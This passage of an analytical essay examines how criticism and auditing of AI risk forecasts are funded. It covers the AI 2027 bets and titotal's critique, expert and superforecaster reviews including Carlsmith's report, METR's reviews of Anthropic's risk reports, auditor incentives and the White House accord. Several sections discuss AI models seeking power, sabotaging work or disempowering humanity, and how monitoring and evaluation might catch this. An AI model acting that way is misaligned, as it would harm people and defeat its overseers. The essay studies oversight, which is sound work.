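The same post announced the first two confirmed bets. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. Kulveit wins $100 if he is right in April 2028 and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet is worth taking only if he is more than 89% sure. The post's writer thought Kulveit was almost certain to win.

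Bets avoid one weakness of bounties, which is that the sponsor decides who has won. Guillermo Rauch will judge Basch's bet. For Kulveit's, the parties will choose from Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three best AI models of the day. The project thanked Mowshowitz, among others, for reviewing AI 2027 before publication. A critic who loses a bet also loses the stake, whereas one who makes a mistaken bounty claim loses only the time spent on it.

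A bet on an arrival date does not show which assumption is wrong, and it pays out years later. If the scenario is right, the project will collect from Basch when $100 may hardly matter. The project also found that most of the bets it was offered depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, and it did not want to make the same bet repeatedly. It asked for conditional bets about what would follow such an explosion, which would have tested more of the scenario.

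### titotal's critique

On 19 June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique was almost as long as the supplement it criticised, and focused on the structure of the simulation and its few hundred lines of code.

The simulation relied on METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes that took 4.5 months to double. They gave a probability of about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that rule, n doublings take

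4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so any number of doublings fits into 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, and for later dates the formula gives meaningless complex numbers. titotal acknowledged that this need not disqualify the curve, because a formula can be a good approximation over a short period and fail outside it. The more serious problem is that the curve makes the forecast depend very little on where AI starts or how good it has to become.

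The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, disagreed widely about the second of these. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about six weeks, while Lifland thought ten years. The table shows how long each horizon would take to reach, assuming 167 working hours per month and excluding the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
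|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

An 80-fold disagreement about the requirement changes the date by less than eight months. When the two forecasters' superexponential dates are close, it is mostly because they use the same curve.

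Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, had already made the point about starting conditions by running the full simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Johnson said that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach advanced AI within a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that its implementation was quick and dirty, but replied that nobody should apply the trend to a sloth, because neither the data nor the arguments for the curve extend that far back. It also said it relied more on a second model, which was less sensitive to the curve.

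titotal thought the second model was worse. It was supposed to begin by estimating when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research skills. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code never used the fit. Each forecaster had typed in a date range instead, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell well outside the 80% range that the fit implied.

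The critique also tested the simulation's assumption that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research. When titotal ran that assumption backwards in time, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI assistance was 3% to 30%.

Another complaint concerned a graph on the AI 2027 website, which appeared to show METR's data following the forecast. Each doubling got 15% easier according to the caption, but 10% easier in the model. The last data point was plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15, and the graph left out the two earliest AI models. The simulation did not generate the curve. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, had plotted new AI models against versions of this graph and described the results as weak evidence for the forecast.

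### What the authors conceded

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted three mistakes. He compared the graph with actual runs of the simulation, agreed that it did not represent them, and apologised. He also accepted that the RE-Bench dates were inconsistent with the time-horizon trend, and said the second model perhaps didn't need that step.

The remaining mistake was in an argument for the superexponential curve. The supplement said that companies were releasing models sooner after training them and counted this as a sign of accelerating progress. It suggests the opposite, because if the delay falls from seven months to one, release dates bunch together and a graph of released models makes progress look faster than it was. The authors dropped the argument.

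They paid titotal $500 for pointing out these mistakes. At the advertised rate, three errors come to $300. In their reply, they also conceded two failures of communication. The "exponential" version of the forecast also grew faster than exponentially once the speed-up from AI research was included, and the write-up had not made clear that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. Counting these two failures at the same rate would bring the total to $500, but they did not say how they calculated the payment.

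The AI 2027 forecasters did not accept that their model was bad. Lifland thought it reasonable to include important factors for which nobody has data, and to adjust a fitted curve when there are good reasons to. He had a strong case on RE-Bench, where titotal's unconstrained fit levelled off at a score of about 0.5. METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so no sensible forecaster would have used that fit. Lifland also found titotal's alternative growth curve less plausible than the original. That may be so, but titotal offered it to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Both curves had three adjustable parameters and fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

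The critique also contained an error. titotal had called the treatment of RE-Bench a clear falsehood, partly because the forecasters' date ranges seemed to be missing from the write-up. The ranges were in a table that titotal had overlooked, and titotal withdrew the word "falsehood" and apologised.

Lifland at first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move the authors' overall median. He later added that the resulting changes could plausibly do so.

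### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project later published a fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It rejected most of the criticisms but accepted some. In the time-horizon model with Lifland's parameters, fixing all the problems it accepted from titotal and Johnson moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

That 27-month shift cannot all be credited to titotal. Lifland had put a revised model on the website by 8 June, eleven days before the critique appeared, and its time-horizon version already had a median in 2029. He had been corresponding with both critics by then, and nobody has published a breakdown of who prompted which change.

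A modeler's own forecast can also differ from the model's output. Lifland distrusted the original model enough to put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, while its two versions gave 2027 and 2028. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives his and Kokotajlo's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo (2026) reported.

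| Date of forecast | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | 2028 | The original models, with Lifland adding time for possible mistakes |
| July and August 2025 | 2033 | End of 2029 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and "downlift". Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 2030 | Lifland: early results from a new model. Kokotajlo: events running slower than the scenario |
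| January 2026 | January 2035 | December 2030 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid 2033 | About mid 2029 | New METR data and faster progress in coding |

The critique could have affected Lifland's belief most directly in July 2025, when his median moved by two years. That move was partly due to "downlift", apparently METR's finding that month that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The direct effect of all the corrections together was therefore at most two years. Kokotajlo did not attribute any of his changes to titotal.

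The forecast dates then reversed direction and moved earlier because of new evidence. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought necessary to automate coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027.

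This does not show that the original model was sound, since it could have given roughly the right date for poor reasons. The project's changes suggest that it took the objection to the curve seriously. In the same update, it named disagreement over superexponential growth as a major weakness of forecasting from time horizons. It also added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. It gave the programming method the most weight, partly because the shape of the curve matters less there. Lifland still added time for unknown mistakes in the new model, but less than before because the project had tested it better.

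### What $500 bought

Nobody has published how long the critique took. It includes about a dozen original graphs and several derivations, and titotal had been writing to the authors about the website graph for weeks. The $500 comes to $16.67 an hour if the work took 30 hours, $8.33 if it took 60, and $5 if it took 100. titotal could not have counted on receiving $500, since the authors chose the amount after reading the critique.

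There is no sign that titotal began the critique for the money. According to the critique, titotal was at first happy to dismiss AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed course as the work kept spreading, including through a video with millions of views. titotal was also already interested in the subject. In September 2024, seven months before the bounty existed, titotal published experiments testing another group's claim to have built a superhuman AI forecaster.

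Reputation probably mattered more to titotal than the fee, even though titotal writes under a pseudonym. The critique received 376 points on the forum LessWrong, while none of titotal's previous four posts there had received more than 112. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz told forecasters, "You want peer review? Earn it with views." If he is right, bounties will help least with the obscure assessments that need them most, because a critic gains little reputation by correcting something few people have read.

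The $500 was more a thank-you than a wage. It may have encouraged later critics, and it showed publicly that the project rewards criticism. The AI 2027 team probably did more to improve the critique in other ways. It published its code and answered titotal's questions, and Lifland checked a draft for factual errors. More people had access to the work than examined it closely. Hundreds had reviewed the scenario before publication, although some saw only parts of it. Another reader ran the simulation and found the superexponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero, but admitted in *The practical value of flawed models* to having missed how strange the curve was, along with a number of other faults.

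### Which faults a fee per error reaches

A fixed fee works best for mistakes that both sides can recognise once someone points them out, such as the misplaced data point, the wrong percentage in the caption and the mismatch between write-up and code. These errors are worth paying for because readers rely on the numbers. But a critic earns the same $100 for a slip found in ten minutes as for a structural fault found in 50 hours. That works out at $600 an hour for the slip and $2 an hour for the structural fault, so a critic who cared only about money would look for slips.

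ERROR, a programme that psychologists at the University of Bern launched in 2024 to find mistakes in published scientific papers, has a payment schedule that addresses part of this problem. At its launch it offered reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs for examining a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rose with the severity of any errors. Authors received 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer found no errors or only minor ones. The basic fee gives reviewers a reason to check a paper that may be sound, and to say so if it is. Under the AI 2027 schedule, someone who spent a week confirming that the code was correct would earn nothing. ERROR also separates the sponsor from the author, so the people who made a mistake don't decide whether it counts as one. It pays authors to secure their cooperation, whereas the AI Futures Project cooperated without payment because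 it wanted the criticism.

Neither schedule easily covers disputes about judgement. Titotal mainly criticised the superexponential curve, and the authors agreed that choosing it was fairly arbitrary but still considered it reasonable and never classed it as an error. A critic also can't easily collect $100 for pointing out a missing factor, such as regulation or a shortage of data, because every model leaves something out and the dispute is over whether the omission matters.

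Error bounties are harder to apply to objections about framing. titotal's broadest objection was that the supplements made a set of guesses look like rigorous research. Lifland partly agreed in the discussion afterward. He said the timelines forecast did not prominently explain how much it relied on the authors' choice of parameters, and that it perhaps should have had a disclaimer. He hesitated to add one because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he admitted this could be motivated reasoning. He thought the forecast's opening graph already conveyed some of the uncertainty because it included estimates by the outside group FutureSearch, whose median was 2032.

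Correcting the supplement was also unlikely to change the scenario that most people read. In August 2026, Lifland said on episode 50 of AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, that the timelines forecast had mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning. They had finished it late, and moving the scenario's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

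## Reviews commissioned from named experts and auditors

titotal examined AI 2027 unprompted, and the AI Futures Project decided on a payment afterwards. A commissioned review reverses that order: the sponsor engages a named critic first, usually for a flat fee, and learns the conclusion later.

In journal peer review, an editor who had no part in writing the paper chooses the reviewers, who are usually anonymous and unpaid, and their objections can stop publication. A commissioned reviewer can't stop publication, so the sponsor can publish the assessment unchanged, with the review and a reply beside it. A contest entrant chooses which work to criticize, as Jennifer Lin did with Biological Anchors, and earns nothing unless the judges like the entry. Commissioned reviewers don't run that risk, so they are freer to report that work is sound or to raise a doubt that changes nobody's mind. But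 the sponsor may choose reviewers who are likely to agree with it.

### Open Philanthropy's expert reviewers

Around 2021, Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review several long reports that informed its thinking about AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher there, wrote two of them. In one, he estimated how soon AGI might arrive using only very general evidence, such as how long people had been trying to build it. In the other, he examined whether AI could cause explosive growth, in which world output grows by 30% a year, doubling about every 2.6 years.

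Five people reviewed the growth report. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked for the Future Fund, and the forecaster Ege Erdil found little to disagree with. The other three, academic economists who study growth or automation, all had doubts. Dietrich Vollrath thought the probability of explosive growth was "very low. Like 0% low", because he expected problems with output and demand to become severe if productivity rose that fast. Ben Jones called 30% growth "very unlikely", though he presented this as an intuition and said he might be wrong. Paul Gaggl accepted that growth could get that high but questioned how long it could last. His doubt is the least damaging of the three, since even 20 years of 30% growth would multiply world output by 190.

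The reviewers of the report on AGI's arrival objected more to its method than to its answer. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought a final probability of 7.3% was too precise for such vague inputs. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern was uncomfortable with expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability.

The economist Robin Hanson's objection bore more clearly on the result. The model behaved as if AGI had a steady chance of arriving in each period, and Hanson feared that such a model would be least reliable about early dates, which mattered most to the report. Suppose, as an invented example, that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that it arrives within 15 years is 19%. If the arrival date instead follows a bell curve centered on year 50, with a standard deviation of 15 years, the probability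 is only 1%.

In September 2022, people argued in the comments on the Future Fund's prize about what these reviews showed, without mentioning fees. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, had argued that this could be the most important century in history because of AI. He wrote that the hypothesis had survived all the scrutiny and that he now believed it more strongly. nostalgebraist replied that many of the reviewers disagreed strongly with the reports. By nostalgebraist's count, all three reviews of the AGI report and two of the economists' reviews were strongly negative, meaning that someone who agreed with them would not use the reports to make decisions as Karnofsky and Beckstead did.

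Davidson answered that the reviews were more positive than this suggested. Halpern had called the AGI report the most serious attempt at such an estimate that he had seen, and Jones had praised the growth report as balanced and clear. Davidson added that complaints about false precision do not show whether an estimate is too high or too low. He conceded that Jones and Vollrath gave explosive growth a much lower probability than he did, and said he had published replies explaining why he still disagreed. He found the reviews useful because they reduced the worry that he had missed some large consideration. He said that experts still disagreed but that he now understood their reasons.

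Davidson was right about Hájek, Strasser and Halpern, because their objections would apply equally to an estimate of 2% or 20%. He did not dispute nostalgebraist's reading of Hanson. On growth, nostalgebraist had the better case, because someone who puts a probability near zero has rejected the conclusion, even if they like the presentation.

Davidson kept his conclusions because he was looking for arguments he had not considered, and he did not count an expert's low probability as one. That is defensible, since economists' intuitions come from an economy in which people do most of the work. But with this approach, a sponsor that has already heard most of the arguments can keep its view however many experts reject it. Commissioning specialists makes most sense if the sponsor gives their judgement some weight even when they cannot fully explain it.

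### The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith

Open Philanthropy also sought reviews of a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, another of its researchers, on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith divided the question into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about AI, put the figure above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its structure lowered the estimate. The report treated catastrophe as requiring six things to happen, so doubt about any of them reduced the estimated risk. Soares thought survival required many things to go right, so doubts should instead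 reduce the estimated chance of survival.

The best-documented payment was for a review by superforecasters. The Future Fund started the project in 2022 with Good Judgment, which was also to supply the backup jury for the Fund's prize. When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding, so Carlsmith's employer paid for the criticism of his work. The forecasters wrote reviews and gave probabilities separately, then questioned one another on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May 2023. The table gives the medians.

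| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building it so that it does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive | 40% | 58% |
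| Some of these systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters considered the first three premises, taken together, twice as likely as Carlsmith did, and the rest about 50 times less likely. The largest single difference was over whether AI that had already done enormous damage would go on to take over completely. The forecasters evidently thought people would notice the damage and stop the AI.

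The forecasters' overall figure of 1% is five times the product of their medians for the separate questions. The product of the medians need not equal the median overall answer, so this isn't necessarily a mistake, but it fits Soares's complaint that dividing a risk into many steps produces low numbers. The survey asked the forecasters about this possibility directly. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying those figures gives at least 2.4%, so quoting only the 1% understates the forecasters' concern.

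Carlsmith published the results and said he had moved only somewhat towards them. He found the written arguments unpersuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, and had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. He also thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasters have no special skill. But he accepted that lower numbers had to reduce his worry if higher ones would have increased it.

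He also conceded that much of the disagreement might be about how much weight to give considerations that everyone already knows, which weakens his main reason for not changing his view. Good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in that kind of weighing, and it is hard to put into a written argument. The sponsor had paid for the judgement of people with good records but gave most weight to their written arguments. Still, those records were for questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has shown that the skill carries over to questions about 2070.

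### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anyone could read Carlsmith's report and check its reasoning. But much of the evidence behind a company's safety report is secret, so outside reviewers depend on the company to share it.

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to METR's *Updates* page. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models took on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report. METR thought this came closer to the outside scrutiny it wanted, but warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

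In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on similar terms and commented on the redactions. Such an arrangement lets an outsider tell readers whether the redacted passages would change their view of the report.

METR did less of this in its May review, which found that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, all unpublished. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out. Its criticisms concerned what it could judge. METR wrote that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also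 thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

The August report raised the same issue. Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI was speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The report said Anthropic's models had not reached that point, and Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

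METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If Anthropic now makes two years' progress in one, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra year, which would put Anthropic slightly short of its threshold. This rough calculation shows why METR called it plausible, but not certain, that the models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own published estimates had also been rising. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

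The terms of the investigation let Anthropic redact anything non-public from METR's account. In return, METR could reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended much on the redacted material, and it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. The redactions METR had commented on in March were to Anthropic's own report, but by November Anthropic was redacting METR's. Sam McCandlish said in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and the second is a safety concern, but they make it impossible for an outsider to tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

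According to TheZvi, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A reviewer's finding is more believable when it contradicts their own forecast, but that doesn't help readers check the hidden evidence.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic did not pay for these reviews, since METR takes no money from AI companies. The donors METR lists include the Audacious Project, the UK's AI Security Institute, several foundations and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small amount from a technical contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR's policy is to disclose, in the relevant assessment, any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

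Some evaluators accept company money. Epoch AI, which relies mainly on grants and donations, built a leading mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. Commercial audit firms such as Schellman depend on fees from the businesses they examine. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, has written about AI audits.

If Anthropic fell out with METR, METR would lose its access to the company but keep its income, whereas a commercial auditor that fell out with a client would lose both. Epoch AI is somewhere in between, though it has fewer chances to embarrass a client by measuring how well a model does mathematics than it would by judging whether the client's safety claims are true.

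An auditor can lose money by reporting honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm makes $200,000 a year in profit from one client and expects to keep it for four more years. If a bad report would lose the client half the time, writing one costs the firm $400,000 on average. If a false clean report has a 2% chance of being discovered, honesty is more profitable only when the penalty exceeds $20 million. If the chance is 20%, the penalty only has to exceed $2 million. This incentive can bias an auditor that takes no bribes and never knowingly lies, because most of its work is deciding which doubtful cases deserve the benefit of the doubt.

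### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

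Under the old system, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements.

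The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

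To check how honest the old system was, Duflo and colleagues also sent engineers to some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. They found that 29% of those auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often only just within it. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit when 59% were.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Those plants had good reason to, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could now expect to see such readings.

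Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firms reported more honestly when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, since reports improved further when it began, but that comparison was not randomised. They thought the parts depended on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take bribes if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose their own. The Gujarat result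 is therefore not evidence for, say, adopting the central pool alone.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord on controlling advanced AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, engage an outside auditor or evaluator to test whether the controls work, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document names no auditors, sets no detailed technical standards for them and imposes no penalties, and that no federal agency supervises compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not settle on a single testing method.

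CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no agreed standard to audit against for the first month.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | White House accord |
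|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic invited METR | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors | The company |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody | Nobody specified |
| What accuracy earns | Nothing extra | Higher pay in the second year | Nothing extra | Nothing specified |
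| Who receives the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | The company's board committee |

The accord resembles the old system in every respect that the experiment changed. METR's arrangement removes the fee, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite. On this evidence, a clean report from an auditor hired under the accord should reassure readers only slightly unless the company publishes the terms and lets someone else repeat part of the work.

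The comparison calls for caution. Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might not apply in other industries. The accord also carries no fines, so a company has less to fear from a bad report than a plant in Gujarat did, and less reason to pressure its auditor, though it still has to consider investors, customers and courts. The lack of fines may also make accurate reports less effective, because Gujarat's plants became cleaner only when such reports reached a regulator that acted on them. And the accord involves only six companies, so an audit firm that loses one of them loses a sixth of the clients the accord has created.

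Repeat measurements would also be harder to arrange. Competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. The method would suit narrower questions, such as how often a monitoring system catches a planted violation. It would work only if developers could not prepare for the test, which a recent pilot suggests is feasible. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts in that pilot.

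Commercial auditors are among those asking for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote about what the headline called a "giant loophole" in the deal, and Fortune disclosed that her firm sells the kind of service she was discussing. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both writers stand to gain from rules that favour established firms. Even so, the Gujarat case supports the point about undercutting, since the going price there was too low to pay for an honest audit.

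MINT Research reports that from 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries of them.

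## Paying opponents to argue with each other

Audits and commissioned reviews rely on one party to report all the evidence it finds, whichever side that evidence supports. A sponsor can instead pay two people who already disagree to each look for evidence that supports their own view. Courts use this approach, and economists have studied when it works better than hiring a neutral investigator. The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Philip Tetlock, has run two trials of paid disagreement about AI risk, but neither brought the two sides much closer to agreement.

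### Why two opponents can cost less than one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models a decision-maker who can leave things as they are or move in either of two opposite directions. Evidence may exist for moving one way, and separate evidence may exist for moving the other. If both exist, they cancel out and the decision-maker should stay put, just as if neither existed. Finding evidence takes effort that the decision-maker cannot observe. Pay for the search can depend only on the final decision, perhaps because no outsider could settle a dispute over how good the evidence was.

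Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sponsor can raise, lower or keep its estimate of a risk. A proper search for evidence on one side costs $10,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, regardless of what a search on the other side finds. The sponsor hires one neutral investigator and promises a bonus, W, if the estimate changes.

| What the investigator searches | Chance that the estimate changes | Expected gain |
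|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0% | 0 |
| One side | 40% | 0.40W − $10,000 |
| Both sides | 48% | 0.48W − $20,000 |

The second search adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of earning the bonus, because success on both sides doesn't change the estimate. The bonus must therefore be at least $125,000 to cover the second search's $10,000 cost. The sponsor then expects to pay 48% of that, or $60,000, for work that costs $20,000.

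The bonus has to be so large because finding strong evidence on both sides leads to the same decision as doing no work. A bonus for leaving the estimate unchanged would make the problem worse, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

Suppose the sponsor instead hires two opponents and pays one only if the estimate rises and the other only if it falls. Each wins by finding evidence when the other does not, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A bonus of $41,667 is enough to make the search worthwhile. The sponsor expects to pay each opponent $10,000, or $20,000 in all, a third of the cost of the neutral investigator.

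If a search costs K and succeeds with probability x, the neutral investigator needs a bonus of K/(x(1 − 2x)) and each opponent needs K/(x(1 − x)). The neutral investigator's bonus grows without limit as x approaches one half. When x is above one half, a second search makes the bonus less likely, so no bonus of this kind will get a neutral investigator to search both sides.

A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides can also collect the bonus by hiding the evidence for one side. With these numbers, the opportunity arises 16% of the time. If the investigator takes it, the sponsor changes an estimate it should have left alone. Opponents have no reason to hide evidence for their own side, so the sponsor sees the evidence for both. But each opponent will hide any evidence they find for the other side, and the sponsor learns of it only if the other opponent finds it too.

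All this depends on the sponsor paying for decisions rather than evidence. If the sponsor could pay $25,000 for each piece of solid evidence, one investigator would break even on searching each side and would have no reason to hide anything. An error bounty works roughly like that, so a sponsor that can recognise errors does not need opponents. The model better fits questions such as the probability of catastrophe, because people disagree about what counts as evidence for them. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that extends the model to contracts rewarding the information itself, still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. One likely reason is that partisans already want to win. In the example, an opponent who would value victory at $20,000 needs a bonus of only $21,667.

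### What the result needs

The judge must be able to recognise good evidence from either side. Suppose the sponsor is already worried about AI and accepts only half of the sound reassuring evidence it receives. The reassuring opponent's chance of winning falls from 24% to 12%, and the expected bonus falls to $5,000, which no longer covers the cost of the search, so that opponent will stop looking. A biased judge therefore misreads some evidence and also prevents people from gathering more, which makes Thorstad's complaint about Open Philanthropy's all-insider contest panel more serious than it first appears.

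Opponents must also be unable to forge evidence. They may hide it, but if they could invent convincing evidence for free, they would not spend $10,000 searching for real evidence. Much of the case for and against AI catastrophe consists of arguments, which can't be forged like documents but can be persuasive and wrong. When the evidence is a company's private data, as in METR's work at Anthropic, an opponent without access cannot check it.

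Finally, the two sides need similar budgets. Suppose solid evidence exists on both sides, so the estimate should stay where it is. If each side has a 50% chance of finding its evidence, the sponsor wrongly raises the estimate 25% of the time and wrongly lowers it just as often. If a larger budget gives one side an 80% chance and the other has only a 20% chance, the sponsor moves the estimate towards the richer side 64% of the time and towards the poorer side 4% of the time. A judge who knew the budgets could correct for this by ignoring the poorer side's failure to find evidence. This is hard in a public debate, where companies that sell AI may outspend everyone else and readers rarely know how much each side had to spend.

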